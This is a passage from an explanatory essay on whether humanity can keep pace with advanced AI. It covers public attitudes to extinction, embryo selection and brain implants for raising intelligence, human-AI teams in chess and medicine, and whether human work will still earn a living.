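The researchers then adapted Parfit's comparison. They asked 1,251 British people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers asked this group which gap was bigger, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Those who chose the second gap found extinction "uniquely bad", as Parfit did.

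Different groups read different versions. One was about zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. A third included a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future. In the last, if humanity survived, even after losing 80% of its people, it would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The team repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans, and two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. The table shows the share of people with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

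| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Without prompting, most people thought the step to total extinction was the smaller one. Schubert and colleagues suggest that they were thinking about the victims and neglecting the long term. The result for sterilisation is less certain than the others because the increase among Americans could have been due to chance. By contrast, in a sample of 71 people whose main cause was reducing the risk of extinction, 86% of those with the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version, and 95% did so when they read about the very good future.

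The large effect of a very good future suggests that many people care about how good the future is, as well as whether it has humans in it. That could make them more open to happy successors. But this version also stated that after extinction "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", which the basic version didn't mention. Some respondents may have been reacting to that loss, and an AI that preserved human culture could prevent at least part of it.

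A later project also found that most people think human extinction would be bad, though it didn't repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and 143 people in China about extinction within the next hundred years. In each sample, 66% to 70% said it would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The figures are slightly lower than those from 2019, possibly because the 2019 question didn't offer "neither" as an answer.

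Coleman and colleagues asked people why extinction would be bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a failure of duty to future generations, and the pain of those who died. On average they thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but they tended to think both were bad. This fits the view that being extinct is bad in itself but doesn't prove it, because a painless death can still come too early and without consent.

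Neither team asked about a world in which conscious machines lived on after us. An experiment could add such successors to the story and vary how happy they were, how much human culture they kept, and whether people had agreed to be replaced. If happy successors made extinction seem much less bad even when they had taken over by force, people may care less about consent than the arguments against replacement assume.

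## Can human intelligence be raised fast enough to keep pace with AI?

People who want humanity to continue to direct its own future could try to keep up with AI by becoming more capable themselves. Computer scientists proposed this in the early 1960s, when one of the best AI programs proved plane geometry theorems about as quickly as a Brooklyn high-school student.

### The original programme

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that he had tracked his working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. He once took several hours to convert the results of six experiments into a comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He wanted computers to take over this preparatory work while people chose the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

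Licklider didn't expect the partnership to be permanent. He thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". A study group had told the US Air Force that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider estimated that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He also described a partnership he didn't want, in which engineers automate whatever they can and people do the remaining jobs. He suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines".

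In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart wanted to increase people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He doubted that intelligence was what limited most people. They also depend on their tools, language, methods and training, and he wanted to improve all four together. He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen while a computer worked out that one window would dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to get the next ones. I. J. Good later described a similar feedback loop for machines, but Engelbart's loop includes a person, whose brain stays the same while the tools improve.

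In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought "intelligence amplification" was probably an easier way to create superhuman minds than artificial intelligence. He argued that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, so building on the brain should be easier than working out what a mind is and making one from nothing. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

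So far, building more capable AI has proved easier than raising human intelligence. Vinge was right that the brain already works, but it is very hard to modify. Engineers can copy a program, change it, test it and discard the failures within days, and nobody can do that to a person. AI tools have therefore improved much faster than the people who use them. What people gain from using these tools is a separate question from whether people can become more intelligent, which would require changing the brain, connecting it to something else or copying it.

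### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection begins with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. Software gives each embryo a polygenic score by adding up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants, and the clinic transfers the embryo with the best score.

The size of the benefit depends on order statistics, the mathematics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is:

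gain = *c* × *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, a measure of how widely the predictions spread, and *c* is how many standard deviations above the average the best embryo will typically be. The value of *c* is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Going from ten embryos to a hundred increases the gain by only about 63%, because each new best embryo is harder to find and beats the previous one by less.

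IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points across the population. If a score has a correlation of *r* with IQ, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15*r* points. But embryos with the same parents have only half the genetic variance of the whole population, so the spread among them is smaller:

*s* = 15*r* ÷ √2

The value of *r* must be measured by comparing siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, explains that some early scores partly picked up genes that were common in well-off families, whose children did well for social reasons. Such a score can seem accurate when comparing strangers but be much less useful for comparing two embryos from the same couple.

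Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published the best-known estimates in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They took up the subject partly because human ability is "a major input to scientific progress", according to the abstract in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013). They assumed *s* was 7.5 points, which requires a score that explains half the variation in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add 11.5 points.

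Present scores explain much less. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal, reports that the best score at the time explained 4.9% of the variation. It puts the ceiling for scores of this kind at 14%, which would yield a gain of about 6 points from selecting among ten embryos. A newer commercial score appears to exceed that ceiling. It correlates at about 0.45 with underlying ability among siblings, so it explains about 20% of the variation.

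Most of that difference comes from a statistical correction. The newer score's raw correlation with a 13-question test was about 0.36, which means it explained about 13% of the variance, just below the ceiling. Its developers then adjusted for the imprecision of such a short test. The adjustment is reasonable, since parents would be selecting for ability rather than luck on a particular day. However, the developers kept secret how they built the score, so outsiders can't fully check it.

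The table applies the formula to each level of accuracy and gives the expected gain in IQ points.

| Embryos to choose from | Older score (4.9%) | Newer commercial score (about 20%) | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 12.0 | 18.8 |

Companies already sell embryo selection by estimated IQ. Nucleus Genomics projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). If that is the gap between the best and worst embryos, the gain over a random choice is half that, about 7 points, close to the figure for the newer score. If it were the gap between the best embryo and the average one, the score would have to explain about 77% of the variation in IQ, far more than any known predictor does.

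Real patients would gain less than the table suggests. The median patient has about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis on gwern.net, used the best score available in 2016, with which selecting from ten embryos would gain about 3 points. After allowing for losses, it estimated gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points for two groups of patients. Professional societies have warned that polygenic screening isn't ready for clinical use, according to the review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, says some organisations have called the start-ups' promises reckless, though scientists are divided.

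Even a small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. Of 100,000 people with an average IQ of 100, about 135 score above 145. If the average were 7.3 points higher and the spread were the same, about 600 would. If scientific breakthroughs depend heavily on exceptional people, a country that used embryo selection widely might eventually make noticeably more of them.

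Larger gains would require making eggs in the laboratory. If clinics could turn skin cells into eggs, they could choose among hundreds of embryos. They might also go through several generations without anyone being born, by turning cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm and selecting again. Shulman and Bostrom thought that five rounds of choosing the best of ten might add up to 65 IQ points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated in 2016 that this was at least ten years away, and possibly decades. Biologists have bred mice from laboratory-made eggs, but making human eggs this way is still experimental.

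There is some evidence that higher polygenic scores keep helping. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* found that the relationship with ability stayed linear across the range, and that people three standard deviations above the average score did about one to two standard deviations better on cognitive and educational outcomes. But repeated selection would soon produce combinations of genes that no living person has, and nobody knows whether the relationship would hold for them. Editing genes directly would avoid the need for many embryos, but each edit would add very little, and researchers mostly don't know which variants cause the differences and which are only correlated with them.

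### Connecting brains to computers

An implant could help people who are already adults. Electrodes in the brain pick up the firing of nearby neurons, and software learns which patterns go with which intended movements or words. Such implants have let some paralysed people control a computer or speak. In 2024 the first person to receive a Neuralink implant reached 8 bits per second when choosing targets with a cursor. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) A Stanford team reported in 2023 that it had decoded a woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong.

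These rates are already close to what an able-bodied person achieves. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A very fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for people playing video games and solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, nearly all of which the brain discards on the way to a decision.

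Zheng and Meister therefore predict that a healthy person with an implant would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that the estimate leaves out much of what the brain does, such as the continuous control of muscles that keeps a person upright. Their objection is fair if the figure is meant to describe the whole brain. But someone who wants to reason alongside an AI needs faster deliberate thought, which better access to the brain's control of balance wouldn't provide.

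Higher data rates are possible when an implant works with sensory signals. In 2025 the company Paradromics reported a rate of more than 200 bits per second in sheep, measured by decoding which tones the animals were hearing. Vinge suggested in 1993 that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second. But people can already take in more through their eyes than they can think about. A faster route for the same information wouldn't make a difficult proof easier to follow, and nobody knows how to write an understanding of the proof into someone's brain.

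Implants also require surgery, and regulators have so far allowed them mainly for people with serious medical needs. About twenty people had received Neuralink's implant by January 2026. Even if healthy people could get one, it would replace their typing, and typing isn't what keeps most scientists from making discoveries.

### Copying a brain

Uploading would remove the limits set by the brain's speed and the years a child takes to grow up. If software could reproduce a particular person's mind, it might run ten times faster than the original, and a research institute could make a thousand copies of its best scientist overnight. Whether a copy would be the same person is a separate question. To upload someone, researchers would need a map of the brain's connections (a connectome), an account of how each cell behaves, and enough computing power to run the simulation.

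The maps are improving quickly. In 2024 an international team published the connectome of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contained about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was alive. The data filled 1.6 petabytes. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so a map in the same detail would fill nearly two million petabytes.

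A map of a brain's wiring doesn't show what the brain will do. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, and they still can't reproduce everything the worm does. The map leaves out how strong each connection is, how chemicals in the brain alter it and how it changes with learning. Simplified simulations can still be informative, such as one that Philip Shiu and colleagues built from the fly's wiring in 2024, which correctly predicted which neurons would make a fly start feeding. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body that walked and groomed itself, although many of the movements relied on ready-made controllers. The result is impressive, but it isn't a copy of an individual fly with its memories.

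Current methods also destroy the brain by cutting it into extremely thin slices. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies before the technology is ready, according to Torres. This makes sense for someone who hopes to benefit from uploading one day, but it can't help anyone keep pace with AI in the next few years.

### An embryo selected in 2027

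Suppose a couple choose the best of ten embryos in 2027, using the best available score, and everything goes well.

| Year | The child's age | What the child might be doing |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | Being born |
| 2046 | 18 | Leaving school |
| 2053 | 25 | Starting to contribute to research |
| 2063 | 35 | Leading a research team |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave much earlier dates for AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, that AI will exist about 26 years before the child starts work, and perhaps before the child is born.

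This forecast comes from a small group that had recently expected a later date, and it could easily be wrong. But it would have to be very wrong for embryo selection to keep pace. If the AI arrived in 2047, twenty years later than forecast, the child would be 19 and would have gained about 7 points over a randomly chosen sibling, while the AI could go on improving every few months.

More money can speed up genetic research, but it can't do much to shorten the years children take to grow up. Repeated selection and embryo editing would involve the same delay, and they would start later because the techniques aren't ready. Among methods that change a person's brain, only one that worked on adults could avoid this delay, and so far no drug, implant or gene therapy makes a healthy adult dramatically more intelligent.

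AI might help to find a way to raise human intelligence. Torres quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that a century of medical progress in a few years could bring "the ability to increase human intelligence". But this enhancement would depend on very capable AI already existing. It could help people catch up only if the AI paused its own advance, or if people had stopped its development at a level that was useful for biology but still safe.

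### Joining the machines

Musk and Altman have both concluded that people should merge with AI. Presenting Neuralink's work in 2019, Musk said that a high-bandwidth interface would let people "go along for the ride". Altman wrote in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out what a successful merger would look like. Torres says Altman regards merging as the only way for people to survive superintelligence. In January 2026 Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced that it had raised about $250 million from investors including OpenAI. The company hopes to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, which could reach more of the brain than electrodes, with less surgery.

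Their argument is that AI will far exceed unaided people, so the only people who still matter will be those who are part of it. Critics reply that connecting two minds doesn't make the weaker one any stronger. Suppose a general has an implant that links her to an AI strategist far better than she is. She states her aim, the AI sends a plan into her mind and she approves it. A faster link means that she receives the plan sooner, but she still can't tell whether it is a good one. The AI has done the thinking, and she has become part of what Licklider called a humanly extended machine. (Someone who goes along for the ride isn't usually driving.)

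People could stay in charge of much faster machines even though human thought is slow. At 10 bits per second, a person can choose among about a thousand options every second, which is far more choice than any president exercises. But the options would have to be presented honestly, and people would have to understand them well enough to choose well. That depends on whether the AI is trustworthy and explains itself clearly, which it could do on an ordinary screen.

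A defender of merging could answer that the general's implant is too shallow. In a real merger, the machine would act as extra brain tissue, and she would experience its reasoning as her own. Vinge doubted that adding a dense grid of connections to a fully developed brain would be enough to achieve this, and suggested that the grid might have to be present while an embryo's brain was developing. He proposed trying this in animals and didn't expect success in the first years. If he was right, the deepest form of merger would face the same delay as embryo selection, because the people who had it would first have to grow up.

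### Waiting for better humans

Other people accept that enhancement will lose the race, and want to stop the race. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments should halt work on superintelligence, and they see making people smarter as one of the more promising uses of the time. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at their institute, now promotes research on genetic methods for the same reason. Their argument has three main steps:

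1. Researchers don't know how to make a superintelligence that wants what people want, and may not be capable of working it out in time.
2. Considerably more intelligent people would be more likely to succeed, and they would start out with human values because they would be human.
3. So the world should delay superintelligence until such people exist and have had time to work on the problem.

This plan is reasonable for someone who thinks a failed attempt would kill everyone. If embryo selection were the only method, the halt would have to last until at least the 2050s, and the first people to benefit would be only slightly more capable than the siblings who could have been born instead. Waiting for repeated selection would take longer. Nearly every government able to build advanced AI would have to maintain the halt through many changes of leadership, and people would meanwhile die of diseases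 that AI might have cured.

Vinge thought no such halt could hold, because banning the technology would only ensure that somebody else got it first. If he was right, the plan fails. But if governments can enforce a halt for decades, ordinary researchers would also have that time to work on the problem, and they might solve it before the enhanced children grew up.

The second step of the argument is also open to doubt. Intelligence helps people build dangerous AI as well as safe AI, and some enhanced researchers might prefer to build the dangerous kind. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building machines, but he decided that it wasn't. He said that evolution had left people with a deadly competitiveness, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon".

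He had a point about the most extreme enhancements. But people have long lived with very intelligent humans, who are mostly neither saints nor tyrants, and a gain of 7 or even 20 points would usually leave someone within the known human range. Nobody has comparable experience with powerful AI. The advantage of starting from a human shrinks as the enhancement grows, so it is smallest for enhancements large enough to matter in a contest with superintelligence.

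### Who would get it?

One of Vinge's early readers warned him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". D'Agostino (2026) writes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Rich parents could give their children higher intelligence as well as better schools, and those children could then afford still better methods for their own children.

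The usual reply is that new technologies start out expensive and become cheap, and that governments can pay for people who can't afford them. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated in 2016 that selection added about $1,500, plus $200 per embryo, to the cost of IVF. Many countries spend more than that on one year of a child's schooling. Everyone can also benefit from what a few people discover, as patients do when they take a drug they couldn't have invented.

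This is a good reply for embryo selection as it exists now. A gain of a few points is small compared with the advantages rich children already have, and the unfairness is a better argument for public funding than for a ban. But even free treatment wouldn't reach everyone, because IVF is unpleasant and often fails. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that probably no more than about a tenth of Americans would ever use it for this purpose.

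The reply is much weaker for a gain of 65 points. People with that advantage might discover a great deal that helped everyone else, but the unenhanced majority would have trouble checking their claims or noticing when they had stopped being helpful. Depending on them would be much like depending on a superintelligent machine.

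## Does working with AI make people more capable or obsolete?

Many people already work with AI, which requires no implant or selected genes. A person working with AI can usually do more than they could alone. But the AI might do just as well without them, and then nobody would need the person.

People can become obsolete in three ways. They are obsolete at a task when their help no longer improves the machine's result. They are obsolete in the economy when their work can't earn them a living. And they are obsolete in their own eyes when they feel inferior to machines. Each can happen without the others. Computers have played better chess than any grandmaster for about twenty years, but the best grandmasters still earn a living because audiences want to watch people play. A nurse every hospital wants to hire might still feel inferior to a machine that never gets tired.

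The philosopher Günther Anders, a German Jew who had fled the Nazis, described this feeling of inferiority in his 1956 book *The Obsolescence of the Human* (also known in English as *The Obsolescence of Man*). He called it Promethean shame, after the Titan who gave humans fire. According to *Technological Totalitarianism*, a Political Theology essay on Anders and AI, he thought people had come to revere the speed, strength and precision of their products, and to feel ashamed that they themselves weren't products that could be designed and improved. Anders recalled visiting a machinery exhibition in 1942 with a friend who hid his hands behind his back, as if they were too clumsy to show beside the machines.

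Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, objects that Anders blames mechanisation for this shame and neglects capitalism. Anders held that workers longed to overcome their bodily limits to meet the demands of production, and Dawsey asks where the owners who set those demands fit into his account. This is a good objection about wages, since a machine's effect on workers depends heavily on who owns it and why they bought it. But sharing the profits wouldn't necessarily remove the shame, because a person could live comfortably on their share and still feel useless.

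### What happened in chess

Chess players have worked with computers since the two were roughly equal in strength, and chess games have clear results. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where each had a PC to check his ideas during the game. Kasparov called this format "advanced chess". He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but with them the match ended 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explains that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games can't prove much, but his explanation is plausible. The computers helped both men make fewer blunders, which made one of Kasparov's distinctive skills much less useful.

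In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament, in which players could use any help they liked. Kasparov reports that teams of people and machines beat even the strongest computers playing alone, and that a strong player with an ordinary laptop was too good for Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer. Grandmasters entered with several computers each, but the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with ratings of 1685 and about 1400, who used three computers. *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) reports that in the final they beat Vladimir Dobrov, a Russian grandmaster with a strong colleague and computers of his own, by 2.5 to 1.5.

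Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually narrowed a decision to three moves or fewer, divided the analysis between them and compared different programs' evaluations of the promising lines. They had learned how each program evaluated certain kinds of position, and where it didn't search far enough ahead. In the decisive game they rejected the move that almost every program ranked first, because they thought another would force Dobrov to misplace his queen. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a good process could beat a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

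Managing chess engines well turned out to be a different skill from playing chess well. Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities* reports that Krakowski, Luger and Raisch studied 3,281 chess competitions, comparing how players did with and without engines. The engines made the players' traditional strengths obsolete, but players now differed in new abilities, which were either unrelated to the old ones or went with being worse at ordinary chess.

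*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that human-machine teams, known as "centaurs", outperformed the best humans and the best machines in the freestyle chess tournaments of 2005 to 2008. But in 2017 a program playing alone won a large freestyle tournament and the best centaur came third, although Kasparov said the same year that a suitable operator could still improve on the top machines. Much of the human's job in a centaur had been to decide which program to follow when the programs disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes how researchers then gave that job to a program. They combined up to ten AI systems with different styles, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone, itself one of the strongest chess programs.

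The change also shows in correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may legally use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world championship with a score of plus two, including one win that came from a clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship, decades earlier, had scored plus twelve. Strong tournaments now regularly end with every game drawn. As recently as 2017, Edwards could beat the Russian correspondence champion with a move he had thought of himself and confirmed with a computer. He thinks the main hope left for humans is slow manoeuvring whose purpose engines can't detect. In the championship final, he spent 37 moves provoking his opponent to advance one pawn. The next stage of the plan would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let his opponent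 claim a draw, so he tried another plan, and the game was drawn.

All those draws don't prove that people contribute nothing. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so a game in which both humans helped would end the same way as one in which neither did. A clean test would run the same engine on the same computer with and without a person. In a related experiment, Shoresh paired Leela, a superhuman engine, with Maia, a program that imitates human players. He found that the pair could do much better together if something chose the right partner for each move. But a network he trained made that choice better than a chess expert did. Because Maia is also a program, the result supports mixing different ways of playing more than it supports employing people.

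Meanwhile, people got better at chess. Kasparov points out that a child in a country with few coaches can now practise at home against a top-level computer opponent. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at fifteen in 1958, and nobody beat his record until 1991. Players then beat it twenty more times by 2010. Computers made people better at chess during roughly the same years that people stopped being able to help a computer win.

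### Does a person still improve the result?

In chess, AI still helps people play better, even though people stopped improving the AI's play long ago. Many experiments test only whether the AI helps. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) warn that better human performance doesn't establish what they call synergy, where a team does better than either of its members alone. Of the 84 strands of chess research they examined, published from 2023 to 2026, only seven measured synergy. None of the seven involved language models, the kind of AI that most people now use.

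The largest study of this question outside chess is already dated. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a substantial gain, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 55% accuracy, an AI reached 73%, and the two together reached 69%, so the people would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time.

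Some teams did succeed. When people classified photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI that was right only 73% of the time. They seem to have known when to ignore it. Across all the experiments, teams tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was. Teams did worse than the better partner by 0.27 standard deviations on decisions, but better by 0.19 on creative tasks, such as writing. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, though, and the gain on them could have been due to chance.

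The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so few involved anything like today's models. If the pattern still holds, teams will do worse relative to AI alone as AI becomes better than people at more tasks. But a team does worse than its better member only if people overrule good advice or accept bad advice too often, and Cramton and Stephen show that a good method can greatly reduce such mistakes. The average measures how people did with the methods they happened to use, so someone designing a hospital or a court could aim to do better.

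Several of the most striking recent results come from testing AI and people separately. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study published in Science in which an AI system and a group of generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The study is good evidence that the AI was better at these diagnoses, but it can't show whether a physician working with the AI would have done better or worse than the AI alone.

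Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) also compared AI with people, on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, decided which experiments to run and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Licklider's partnership had reserved this kind of work for people. People still set the tasks in *TasteVal*, but the part of research that he left to them is getting smaller.

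The Remote Labor Index tests AI alone on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, which means it still fell short of the professional on most projects. The index doesn't measure how well a freelancer would do with the same AI. That comparison probably matters most to a client, who could hire someone to catch the AI's failures.

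The best evidence for teams of people and AI comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, after unaided mathematicians had failed for 167 years. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But nobody tested whether Claude could have found the proof without him, so we can't tell from his account how much his guidance mattered or whether the next version of Claude would need it. Their collaboration resembles chess in the centaur years, when people supplied the plan and machines did the calculation.

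Working with AI may also leave people less capable when it isn't there. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths fell from about 28% before the clinics adopted it to about 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop. Still, a doctor with a reliable assistant has little reason to keep practising finding growths unaided, unlike a chess player, who trains with an engine but must later play without it.

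### Will people's work still earn a living?

People could be worse than AI at every task and still have jobs, because an employer only needs their work to be worth the wage. Economists disagree about how much those jobs would pay.

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that AI threatens workers partly because researchers have aimed to imitate people. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine's intelligence be tested by whether it could pass for a human in written conversation, and researchers have pursued imitation ever since. Brynjolfsson argues that when a machine does what a worker already does, the worker becomes easier to replace and loses bargaining power. If it helps the worker do something new, the worker is still needed and can insist on a share of the gains. He adds that imitation limits what AI can achieve, since automating every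 job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks plenty of clay pots but not new inventions such as penicillin.

In his trap, a few people control the machines, and everyone else depends on those few and cannot improve their own position. Losing political influence along with bargaining power would make the trap even harder to escape. He thinks engineers, executives and governments all have too much incentive to automate. The United States, for example, taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital, which rewards a company for replacing a worker with a machine.

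The tax argument is persuasive, but society may not always be able to choose between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. Chess engines were excellent assistants in 2005, but they improved until human players had nothing to add, and nobody had to decide to replace the players. An AI that helps one lawyer do the work of three can also put two lawyers out of work immediately, unless people want three times as much legal work.

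More hopeful economists appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that people can do worthwhile work even if someone else is better at everything. Suppose an accountant completes one set of accounts an hour, and an AI running on a rented computer completes 50. The same hour of computing could earn $1,000 if the AI designed drugs instead, so using it for accounts means giving up $20 for each set. A company would therefore rather pay the accountant any wage below $20 an hour and use the AI to design drugs.

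This reasoning depends on computing being scarce. If there were enough computers to design every useful drug and do all the accounts as well, an hour spent on accounts would cost only the price of running the machine. The highest wage the accountant can get is:

highest hourly wage = value of an hour of computing in its next best use ÷ sets of accounts the AI completes in that hour

Suppose the accountant needs $12 an hour for food, rent and other essentials.

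| What happens | Value of an hour of computing elsewhere | Sets the AI completes per hour | Highest wage | Enough to live on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1,000 | 50 | $20 | Yes |
| AI gets twice as fast at accounts | $1,000 | 100 | $10 | No |
| Computing becomes plentiful | $100 | 50 | $2 | No |
| AI finds more valuable things to do | $5,000 | 50 | $100 | Yes |

The accountant has a comparative advantage in every row but can't live on the wage in two of them. Comparative advantage can show that a person is worth hiring at some wage, but not that the wage will be enough to live on. An optimist expects the last row, believing that AI will keep creating more valuable uses for computers faster than companies can build the computers, which could continue for a long time. A pessimist expects the middle rows, because companies can build more computers much faster than people can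 learn new trades. AI might also make essentials cheaper, so that $10 would buy what $12 does now. But data centres need land and electricity too, which could keep rent and power bills high, and cheap software would do little to help somebody who can't pay the rent.

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that human labour would lose its place in production as horses had lost theirs to the tractor. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the early twentieth century to about 3 million in 1960. The economist Gregory Clark observed in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always a wage at which the horses could have stayed in work, but it didn't cover their feed. Machines increased the demand for horses before displacing them. Railways created so much carting to and from stations that the number of horses grew for decades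 in the age of steam. Rising employment in the early years of AI therefore wouldn't show that people are safe from replacement.

The analogy has weak points, however. A horse can do only a few jobs, while a displaced typist can become a teacher. Customers also often want a human priest, coach or singer, but hardly anyone insisted that a horse deliver their coal. These differences matter less if AI learns the new jobs as quickly as people do, and there may not be enough jobs for which customers want a person. Owners also bred horses according to demand, whereas demand for workers doesn't control the number of people.

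The biggest difference between people and horses is that people can own property and vote. If wages collapsed, people could live on shares in AI companies or on payments funded by taxes on those companies. That would save them from the fate of the horses, but it wouldn't restore their economic role. They would also need to have bought the shares or passed the laws before it was too late.

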